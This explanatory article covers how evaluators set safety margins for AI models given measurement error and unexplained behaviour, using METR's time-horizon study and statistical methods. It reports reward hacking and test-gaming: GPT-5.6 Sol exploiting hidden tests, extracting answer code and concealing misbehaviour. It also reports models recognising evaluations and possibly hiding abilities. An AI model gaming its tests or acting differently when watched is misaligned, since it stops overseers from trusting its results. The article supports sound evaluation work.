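# Unmodelled behaviour in AI safety evaluations and the safety margins set for it

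## What unmodelled behaviour, measurement error and safety margins are

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a set of tests used to estimate how much harm the model could do, including which dangerous tasks it can carry out and how often it does things its developer has forbidden. Every evaluation has some *unmodelled behaviour*, which is anything the model does during the tests that the evaluator's account of it neither predicts nor explains. Developers and outside evaluators use the results to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so someone has to choose a *safety margin* to allow for this behaviour. The margin is the distance between the estimated risk or capability and the level that counts as unacceptable.

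### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model (METR, 2026). METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI model's time horizon. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, which shows the chance of success falling from near certainty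 on short tasks to near zero on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

Fitting the curve requires counting every run as a success or a failure, but many of Sol's runs fit neither category because the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. METR then calculated the horizon three ways.

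| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

The intervals show sampling error, the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks and runs. Under the standard method, sampling error could raise the estimate by a factor of about 3.5, to 40 hours. Counting the same runs as successes raises it by a factor of at least about 24, so the choice of treatment changed the result much more than sampling error did. The comparison is less clear when the runs are discarded, because the interval then reaches 11,400 hours. But that width also results from the treatment, since discarding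 the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

Part of the effect comes from the test suite. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can solve and tasks it cannot, and the strongest models leave few unsolved (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. With so few long tasks, rescoring a handful of runs can shift the whole curve. More long tasks would probably have narrowed the gap between the three figures, but it might still have been large.

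Each treatment also assumes something about what Sol would have done without the exploit. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have, or that the exploit is as good as a solution. Discarding it assumes that the remaining runs are representative, which requires that cheating had nothing to do with how hard the model found the task. METR has a sound reason for its standard method of counting cheating as failure, since a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But in a test for dangerous capabilities a high score is the bad outcome, and this method gives the lowest of the three estimates.

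Sol's cheating counts as unmodelled because METR could not say when Sol would cheat or what it would have achieved without cheating, even though METR detected the cheating and could describe it in detail. METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

Statisticians use the narrower term *residual* for the variation in results that remains after accounting for every factor in the statistical model. For any one AI model, METR's curve has a single factor, the length of the task, so differences between tasks of equal length all go into the residual. A small residual does not mean that the evaluator has understood the behaviour. If a model passed every task by cheating and nobody noticed, the residual would be zero because the success rate would be 100% at every task length.

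### Random error and systematic error

*Random error* differs from one measurement to the next and shrinks when an evaluator averages independent measurements. *Systematic error* repeats in every measurement made the same way, so taking more of them does not reduce it.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of its runs. The judge, which is the person or AI model that scores the answers, misses 30% of these failures but raises no false alarms, so the measured failure rate will be 7% on average. The random error in that figure is usually measured by the standard error, √(0.07 × 0.93 / n) for n independent runs, which is about 2.6 percentage points at 100 runs and 1.3 points at 400. Using four times as many runs therefore halves the random error, but the measured rate still averages 7% instead of 10% because the judge still misses 30% of the failures.

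The extra runs can even mislead. At 100 runs the 95% interval is roughly 2% to 12%, which includes the true rate of 10%, but at 400 runs it narrows to 4.5% to 9.5% and excludes the true rate. An evaluator who knew the judge's miss rate could divide 7% by 0.7 to get the true rate, but running the model again will not reveal the miss rate. Finding it requires a different check, such as having people rescore a sample by hand.

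The top of such an interval is an *upper limit*, the highest value of a risk compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. Its reliability depends on how completely the interval accounts for sources of error. Sol's upper limit of 40 hours rests on the assumption that cheating counts as failure, and the true value could be higher if that assumption is wrong.

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what the evaluator repeats. Repeating one task six times helps average out luck within a run, but a confusing instruction affects all six runs, and only a fresh sample of tasks would average that out. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, which is mild evidence that the faulty tasks had not distorted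 the earlier estimates much. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements and that no number of additional runs would have exposed.

The human completion times contain both kinds of error. METR's analysis treats them as exact, although some rest on few attempts and some are expert guesses. In the pseudonymous reanalysis *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and found that the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error is hypothetical rather than measured, and the known biases do not all point the same way. METR thinks its human times are probably too long because the people it hires lack the context that professionals have in their daily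 jobs, and times that are too long inflate the horizons. ErnestScribbler, however, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

In the same reanalysis, the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is unsurprising because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when an evaluator compares one model with another. It does not cancel out when the evaluator compares one model with a fixed threshold, so a safety margin for that comparison has to allow for the error.

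The tasks themselves may introduce a larger systematic error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, cautions that the measure is always relative to a domain, a set of tasks and the skill of the people who supplied the human times. Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On METR's strictest scoring, Sol should complete more than half of tasks that long. The two figures come from different models, tasks and ways of judging success, so the gap between them is only suggestive, but more runs on the original suite would never show a gap of this kind.

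METR has since changed the suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

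The model under test can cause some systematic error. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, every run will understate the problem by a similar amount. METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), which thezvi quoted in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

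### Variation that belongs to the model

Some scatter in the results comes from changes in the model's behaviour between runs rather than from error. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third. On the rest it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, even though the judge, the task and the instructions were the same in each run.

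This is *behavioural variation*, and an evaluator who averages it away loses information that matters for safety. In the example of the judge, 1,600 runs would measure the failure rate more precisely than 400 would, but they would not make the model fail less often. If its users run it a million times under similar conditions, it will break the rule about 100,000 times. Behavioural variation is easily confused with random error because it also causes some of it, by making small samples unreliable.

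When the two sources are independent, the variance of the observed results is the sum of two parts:

observed variance = variance in the model's behaviour + variance from the measurement

A better judge or more reliable test software reduces measurement error, but only a change to the model, or to the conditions in which people use it, reduces unmodelled behaviour.

Sol's cheating falls on both sides of this distinction, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. It distorts a measurement of how long a task Sol can complete, but it is the result itself when the evaluator is testing whether Sol keeps to its instructions. METR also treated it as a result, listing cheating and the concealment of misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies.

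Rates of such cheating differ greatly between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives figures from the testing company Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, across 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of scoring rule will rarely matter much at 0.8%, but it could decide the result at 62.8%.

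### The margin as a rule

An evaluator can write the safety margin as a condition that the model has to meet, whatever form of margin a law or a company's policy asks for:

estimate + allowance for random error + allowance for systematic error + allowance for later change < threshold

The margin is the threshold minus the estimate, and it must be larger than the three allowances combined. The last allowance is needed because a model rarely stays the same after the test, as users find better prompts and tools and the developer trains it further. METR allowed for such changes in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and extended its judgement of low risk to further development on the condition that trends held.

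Errors in a quantity like the time horizon multiply, so the estimate is multiplied by each allowance. Suppose, for illustration, that a company had set a threshold in hours and accepted 11.3 hours as the estimate for Sol. Allowing for random error raises this to 40 hours. A systematic allowance of 2.3, the factor from ErnestScribbler's what-if, raises it to 92, and allowing for one further doubling before the next test raises it to 184. The threshold would have to be above 184 hours, which is more than sixteen times the estimate. Even that is less than the 270 hours METR obtained by counting cheating as success.

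The total depends on how the evaluator combines the allowances. Multiplying them assumes that every error is in the dangerous direction. Independent random errors seldom all are, so the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, here on a logarithmic scale. If the factor of 2.3 were also an independent random error, and both factors stood for the same level of confidence, the figure before the final doubling would be about 51 hours instead of 92.

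METR concluded, without applying a numerical rule, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR's reasoning may well be right, but it includes no figure for the distance between Sol and the threshold. Five months later, according to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had released externally at "High", the level below Critical.

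Evaluators and researchers differ over how much the unexplained part of a result should add to the margin. Some think it is mostly the sum of many small causes, so an evaluator can treat it as random error, reduce it by averaging and cover the rest with an interval. Those who prefer to assume the worst reply that the most dangerous behaviour may be hidden in it, and that a test result is at best a minimum. The UK's AI Security Institute described its own cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that way in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Others would first find out what causes the behaviour, and set the margin only for what remains unexplained.

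## The case for treating unexplained variation as random

An evaluator who cannot explain why a model passes one test item and fails another can still measure how much the results vary and report that variation with the score. Similarly, a pollster who picks voters at random does not need to know why each of them votes as they do, because the variation within the sample shows how far its average is likely to be from the electorate's.

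Miller (2024), of Anthropic, applied this reasoning to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which much of current practice follows. Miller argued that evaluations are experiments, although developers mostly reported them as contests for the highest score. A few developers had already published confidence intervals, including Meta in its report on the Llama 3 models, but Miller judged some of these too narrow and others too wide. Miller's methods are textbook statistics. *evalci* (2026), a software package that automates them, describes all its routines as decades old.

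### Random selection and exchangeability

Suppose an evaluator has a list of every task that matters and picks 400 of them at random. Some tasks have ambiguous instructions, some resemble the model's training data, and others differ in ways nobody has noticed. Because the selection doesn't depend on any of these features, each appears in about the same proportion in the sample as in the full list. The standard error accounts for the chance that a feature appears too often or too rarely, and the evaluator doesn't have to identify the feature.

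Test makers rarely have such a list. Miller therefore assumes that the items were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. This makes the items a *random factor*, meaning that they stand for a wider population. If only the tested items mattered, they would be a *fixed factor*. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts treating items as fixed for a driving test with published questions or an important unsolved problem in mathematics, but argues that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability.

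If the test items were not drawn by lottery, treating unexplained variation as random depends on *exchangeability*. Items are exchangeable if the evaluator would give any pattern of results the same probability after shuffling the items. In practice, this means having no reason to expect the model to do better on the tested items than on the untested ones. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, because it allows ten failures in a row to raise the evaluator's estimate of the chance of failure on the eleventh item, provided that failures on any other ten would have raised it equally. It is enough because, by a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, pass-or-fail results from an endless exchangeable sequence behave as if the model had one unknown failure rate and each item were an independent draw at that rate.

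*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) points out that no one can prove a benchmark's items are exchangeable from that benchmark alone. It also finds that treating all items in a large benchmark as independent makes the intervals too narrow, because difficulty varies between subjects. Exchangeability also fails if the model behaves differently when it is aware of being evaluated, because the evaluator then has a reason to expect different results in ordinary use.

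The assumption that unexplained variation is random also fails when test makers choose items for convenience. METR's older tasks, for example, were not exchangeable with most paid work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends sampling real professional tasks by a written rule and scoring them against independently prepared criteria. Its example from legal research takes one request from each client file. This costs far more than reusing a benchmark, but it replaces much of the assumption with a procedure that others can check.

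Related items need a correction even when the selection is random. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's *clustered standard error* allows for this by adding a term for every pair of items in the same group:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs in the same group of (score of one − mean) × (score of the other − mean)

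The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If the scores within each group always agree, each group counts as a single observation. If they are unrelated, the extra term is about zero. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test, by 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Someone has to know which items belong together, but the evaluator doesn't need to know what they have in common.

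### Data variance and prediction variance

A model's results vary partly because items differ in difficulty and partly because the model gives different answers to the same item. Wang calls the first part *data variance* and the second *prediction variance*.

To separate them, let p be the model's chance of failing a particular item, and let m be the average of p over the whole population of items. Score each run 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The distance of any score from the overall average then has two pieces:

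score − m = (p − m) + (score − p)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance. The product of the two pieces drops out because, for any given item, score − p averages zero over repeated runs. That leaves

total variance = average of (p − m)² + average of p(1 − p)

where the first term is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. For pass-or-fail scores the total always equals m(1 − m), so at a given failure rate one part can grow only if the other shrinks.

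With n independent items and K runs of each, the standard error of the average follows from

SE² = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

Repeated runs therefore reduce only the prediction part, while additional items reduce both parts. For a fixed total number of runs, fresh items always give a smaller standard error than repeats. Repeats still make sense because rerunning an old item usually takes much less work than writing a new one.

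How much repeated runs help depends on the model and the test. In Miller's example, a test's items have success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6, and running each item six times cuts the standard error by a third. The gain would be smaller for GPT-5, which gave mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon. If it succeeded half the time on those tasks, and the rest were evenly split between tasks it always passed and tasks it always failed, the data variance would be 1/6 and the prediction variance 1/12. METR's six attempts per task would then cut the standard error by 15%, and even unlimited attempts would cut it by only 18%.

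Miller advises against trying to avoid prediction variance by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. In an example with true-or-false questions, a model at zero temperature always gives whichever answer it previously gave more often, so an item it got right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions does not reduce it. The evaluator has also tested the model at a temperature that its users may not use.

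### The sizes of the two parts

Miller recommended averaging repeated answers but gave no measurements of how much it would help with real models. Wang, who works at Meta, supplied them in December 2025, using more than 100,000 pairs of models and millions of answers to individual questions. For each pair, Wang subtracted one model's score on each question from the other's and measured how the difference varied. Subtracting removes the difficulty the models share, since a question that is hard for both favours neither.

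Prediction variance was usually the larger part of what remained. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, and the standard error due to data was typically less than half that due to prediction. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and found that the standard error due to data was about a sixth of that due to prediction.

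Averaging can therefore greatly increase *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per task in the SWE-bench comparison would let an evaluator detect differences about a quarter as large with the same power. In practice, averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised the observed difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors, and significance usually requires 1.96. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different if the evaluator neither averages nor compares the models question by question. Doing either lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

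The ratio of prediction variance to data variance can change with the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data variance was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, and the analysis omits Miller's correction for related questions. The ratios could be quite different in tests of whether a model deceives users or breaks rules.

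Safety margins pose a further difficulty because an evaluator who compares one model with a fixed threshold has no second model's scores to subtract. Wang found that success rates on individual questions roughly follow a U-shaped Beta distribution, with most questions answered either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Under that distribution, a single model's data and prediction variances are equal, so repeated runs can reduce the standard error by at most 29%. The much larger gains that Wang reports apply to comparisons between models. An evaluator could recover some of these gains by setting the threshold relative to a model already in use, for example as a maximum increase in the failure rate, and giving both models the same questions.

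### Small samples and hierarchical models

Tests of dangerous capabilities often have few items, and the usual formula for a confidence interval works badly on them. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true success rates and between 3 and 100 items each. Even with 100 items, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model passes or fails every item, the formula gives an interval of zero width.

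Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval is a formula from 1927 that avoids both faults. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a statement of which failure rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, extends the Bayesian approach with hierarchical models, which estimate items, subjects and whole domains together. The method assumes that success rates in different domains come from a common distribution, whose centre and spread it estimates from the data. Each domain's estimate then moves towards that centre, and moves furthest where there are few results. This *partial pooling* gives usable estimates from fewer than 20 results per test, which matters because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

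One example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all the items would be about 78%, close to the reasoning score mainly because there were more reasoning items. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domain scores. Both figures are valid, and the evaluator has to decide whether every item or every domain should count equally.

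Luettgau and colleagues also tested several models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model passed or failed all ten attempts. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that gives each task its own success rate, and it fitted the results better than one without separate rates. The pattern also suggests that data variance, which comes from differences between tasks, dominates in tests of this kind, so an evaluator would gain more from new tasks than from more attempts at old ones.

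Partial pooling assumes that domains, as well as items, are exchangeable. That is reasonable if the domains differ by chance, but it could mislead an evaluator if a model is harmless in nine domains and dangerous in a tenth that has only a few results. Pooling would pull the tenth estimate down towards the others. Checking the separate estimates as well takes little extra work. The choice of prior also affects results from small samples, although Luettgau and colleagues reply that a stated prior is at least open to criticism. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents another tool for small evaluations, which uses non-Bayesian methods, but the paper acknowledges that Bayesian ones have advantages there. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* extends statistical modelling to the AI judges that score the answers.

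### From an upper limit to a margin

Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the need for a margin with a company that becomes concerned when a model correctly answers 25% of the questions on a test of dangerous capabilities. A rule based only on the score would class 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky, a distinction few people would make.

A one-sided test avoids this. The evaluator begins by assuming that the model's true failure rate is at or above the threshold, and gives up that assumption only if the result would then be unlikely. At the usual 5% level, the estimate has to be more than 1.645 standard errors below the threshold:

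estimate + 1.645 × SE < threshold

The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper limit, and the smallest acceptable margin is 1.645 standard errors. If the statistical assumptions hold, a model exactly at the threshold will pass about one time in twenty. Using the top of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly stricter, since it adds 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose the threshold is a 10% failure rate and a model fails 7% of its items, as scored by a judge who makes no mistakes. Whether the model passes depends on the number of items and how closely they are related.

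| Test with one run per item | Standard error | Upper limit | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent items | 2.6 points | 11.2% | No |
| 400 independent items | 1.3 points | 9.1% | Yes |
| 400 items as closely related as in MGSM | 2.4 points | 10.9% | No |
| 400 items as closely related as in DROP | 3.9 points | 13.4% | No |

The Wilson formula raises the limits for independent items to 12.4% and 9.4%, but neither decision changes. Running each of the 400 independent items ten times would lower the limit from 9.1% to about 8.6%, if the data and prediction variances are equal.

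If the evaluator instead assumed the model was safe and raised an alarm only when the results showed otherwise, a small test would be easier to pass than a large one. A model that failed 16 of 100 items would not trigger the alarm, because 16% minus 1.645 standard errors is just under the 10% limit. The stricter rule assumes the model is unsafe until the results show otherwise, so an evaluator who collects too little data has to leave a wider margin. This gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test.

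### Agents that fail unpredictably

Critics object that an average can hide the inconsistency that makes a system unsafe. Princeton University researchers made this argument in March 2026 in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, a response to draft guidance on testing language models from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They drew on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five runs of each task. The models' accuracy rose steadily over that period, but their reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe the findings as preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks.

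The central example is a pair of agents with the same average accuracy. One always fails the same identifiable tasks, so its operator can fix those failures or keep the agent away from those tasks. The other fails different tasks in each run, so its operator doesn't know which tasks to fix or avoid. If a report gives only the average, the two agents look equally safe.

Splitting the variance answers this part of the objection. Suppose both agents fail 10% of the time, one always on the same tasks and the other with a one-in-ten chance on every task. Each has a total variance of 0.09 and, with one run per task, the same standard error on average. But the variance is all data variance for the first agent and all prediction variance for the second. The Princeton researchers ask NIST to recommend reporting this split task by task, and they note that the draft already names both sources of variation,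 so they object mainly to reports that discard the detail. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish the result for every item, which would let outsiders calculate the split if the release included repeated runs.

Random variation between runs is hard to separate from consistent differences between tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time, so a few runs can make it look fully reliable. Chance differences between small sets of runs also look like differences between tasks. In Wang's comparison of two models on MATH500 with five answers per question, the estimated data variance was off by about 70% without a correction for this effect, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Errors in the test can also look like consistent failures by the agent, since a correct agent will fail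 every run of an item with a wrong answer key.

Sometimes the average success rate is the wrong quantity to measure. In one of Wang's examples, a model succeeds 10% of the time on every question, while another always succeeds on half the questions and never on the rest. The second model has the higher average, at 50%. But a user who can check the answers and keep trying will eventually get every question right with the first model and only half of them with the second. In a test for dangerous capabilities, that user could be an attacker, and the model with the lower average would be the greater risk. The evaluator can allow for this by estimating the chance of at least one success in many attempts, which is still a statistical estimate with an upper limit.

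The Princeton researchers also object that an average counts a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. An evaluator can address this by scoring each run by the harm done, or by counting severe failures separately against their own threshold. Both methods work when severe failures are common enough to appear in the sample. If none appear, the measured spread is zero. The Wilson formula still gives an upper limit above zero, but that limit depends only on the number of runs and the chosen confidence level.

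## The case for assuming the worst about what is unexplained

If no severe failure appears in 400 independent runs, the Wilson formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.7% on the rate of such failures. That limit holds only if the untested cases resemble the tested ones. Specialists in software safety are wary of assuming this, because a fault in a program is there from the start, and the tests may never have produced the conditions that trigger it.

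### Systematic failures in software

Hardware engineers rely on failure rates because, although nobody can predict when wear or radiation will make a particular component fail, the average time between failures is stable across thousands of identical parts. Software does not wear out. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. The resulting failures look random because they depend on split-second timing, but they come from a design mistake present in every copy of the program.

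Khlaaf, who wrote the paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, takes the definition of a systematic failure from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. Such a failure has a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing something such as the design or documentation. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failure rates is technically infeasible and does little to uncover design faults. Hardware methods that examine one component at a time also miss failures that arise only in the system as a whole.

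Khlaaf argues that hardware methods are even less suitable for language models because the models give different answers to the same question. Whether a particular run goes wrong is a matter of chance, but training has fixed the probabilities, and they are the same in every copy of the model. Two identical electronic parts will probably fail years apart, whereas a weakness in a model is present in all its copies at once, so anyone who finds it in one copy can exploit it in another.

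The doctrine leaves some room for probabilities. In one of Khlaaf's own examples, biased output from a language model has an "occasional" likelihood, meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. A systematic fault does have a failure rate if the inputs that trigger it arrive at a steady rate. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a phrase that always makes a model misbehave. A tester who samples enough ordinary requests will measure a failure rate of about 0.01%, which is correct for ordinary users, but an attacker who has learned the phrase will succeed every time.

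A measured rate therefore describes a model in one use and may be uninformative in another. Khlaaf wants developers to define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system should behave properly, before anyone assesses its risk. General-purpose models have no such definition, so Khlaaf considers their risk intractable to evaluate.

### Lower limits without upper limits

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a related argument about capabilities in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can certainly do that task, but failure shows only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that amount of effort. Better *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, might have led it to succeed. Evaluators have no principled way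 to know when elicitation has reached its maximum, so a test sets a lower limit on what a model can do but no upper limit.

The main example is CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of finding and exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, initially exploited 5% of them. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A confidence interval around the initial result would have fallen far short of these scores. On a test of 100 items, for instance, a 5% success rate has a one-sided upper limit of about 10%.

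Elicitation errors are also systematic, because poor prompts, missing tools and too few attempts all lower the score.

How much this matters depends on who would use the hidden ability. To guard against misuse by people, evaluators only have to find the abilities an attacker could find. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, for example if evaluators can train the model further or test a version without safety training, and attackers cannot. They think current evaluations fall well short of this, and evaluators would lose their advantage if someone stole the model. To guard against a model that pursues its own aims, evaluators would have to draw out its abilities as well as the model itself can, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could.

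Some premises of this argument have more support than others. The buffer-overflow results show that one evaluation stopped far too early, but not that an evaluator who had tried many harnesses and seen the gains shrink would be just as wrong. Later work supports the premise that a model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which models did this. That behaviour alone does not establish that a model has deliberately hidden a dangerous skill.

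Safety policies at several AI companies assume that a milder *precursor* of each dangerous capability will appear first and leave time to react. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this assumption could fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability could be shorter than the time between evaluations, or a common cause could produce both at once. They give no case in which either has happened, so they show that the assumption could fail but not how likely it is to do so.

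Barnett and Thiergart recommend that developers stop work when a model crosses a red line, and that they set such lines much more conservatively than they would need to if tests were reliable. They do not say how much more, and they admit that "conservative enough" may be hard to define. A better definition would not solve this, because the argument that tests give no upper limit on a model's capabilities cannot justify any particular finite margin. It better supports their broader conclusion that developers should not rely on evaluations as the main evidence of safety. An evaluator who still needs a margin has to find another way to estimate how much the test may have missed.

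### Adding errors in a line or by squares

Suppose an evaluator can list nine unexplained influences on a test and believes that each could shift the measured failure rate by an amount a. If the nine are independent random errors, their squares add:

√(9 × a²) = 3a

If the evaluator assumes that all nine make the model look safer than it is, nothing cancels and the sizes themselves add:

9 × a = 9a

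The first method is *root-sum-square addition* and the second is *linear addition*. For k errors of equal size, the linear total is √k times the root-sum-square total, so the difference between the two totals grows with the number of unexplained influences.

The choice between root-sum-square and linear addition can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model fails 7% of its items, the threshold is 10%, and a is half a percentage point. The total is 8.5% with root-sum-square addition, so the model passes, but 11.5% with linear addition, so it fails.

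There are cases in between. If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the combined error is

a × √(9 + 72r)

which gives 3a when r is 0 and 9a when r is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 already raises the total to about 4a. In the example, the model fails once the correlation exceeds 0.375. An evaluator rarely has enough data to estimate a correlation between influences that nobody has explained, which is the main attraction of linear addition. It is safe whatever the correlations are, provided that no single error is larger than a.

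Assuming the worst makes the margin larger than necessary when the errors are independent. Suppose each of nine errors follows a normal distribution and has a one-sided 95% limit of a. The 95% limit on their total is then 3a, and the total would exceed 9a less than once in two million cases. A margin of 9a would reject many acceptable models to guard against a total that almost never occurs.

Whether the errors share a cause matters more than how many there are. Evaluation awareness and weak elicitation each push results in one direction, whereas the known biases in METR's human completion times partly offset one another. An evaluator who knows which errors are related can add them linearly within each group, then combine the group totals by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For three groups of three errors, each of size a, the total is √3 × 3a, or about 5.2a.

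### The most dangerous hypothesis that remains plausible

Linear addition requires a list of errors and a size for each. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead imagine a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which.

Suppose nine of a committee's ten members put the chance that some action causes harm at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%. If the tenth member is right, the average understates the risk almost ninefold. As long as one member is right, the highest estimate cannot understate the risk, because it is at least as high as that member's.

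For any action, someone can invent a theory in which it is disastrous. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the data to update each theory's prior probability to a posterior probability, then set the limit according to the most dangerous theory that remains plausible.

In the simpler version, the observations are independent and come from a source that never changes. With enough of them, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior probability. Let w be a theory's posterior probability and h the chance of harm that it predicts, and let the *cautious theory* be the one with the largest product w × h. By definition,

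w(true) × h(true) ≤ w(cautious) × h(cautious)

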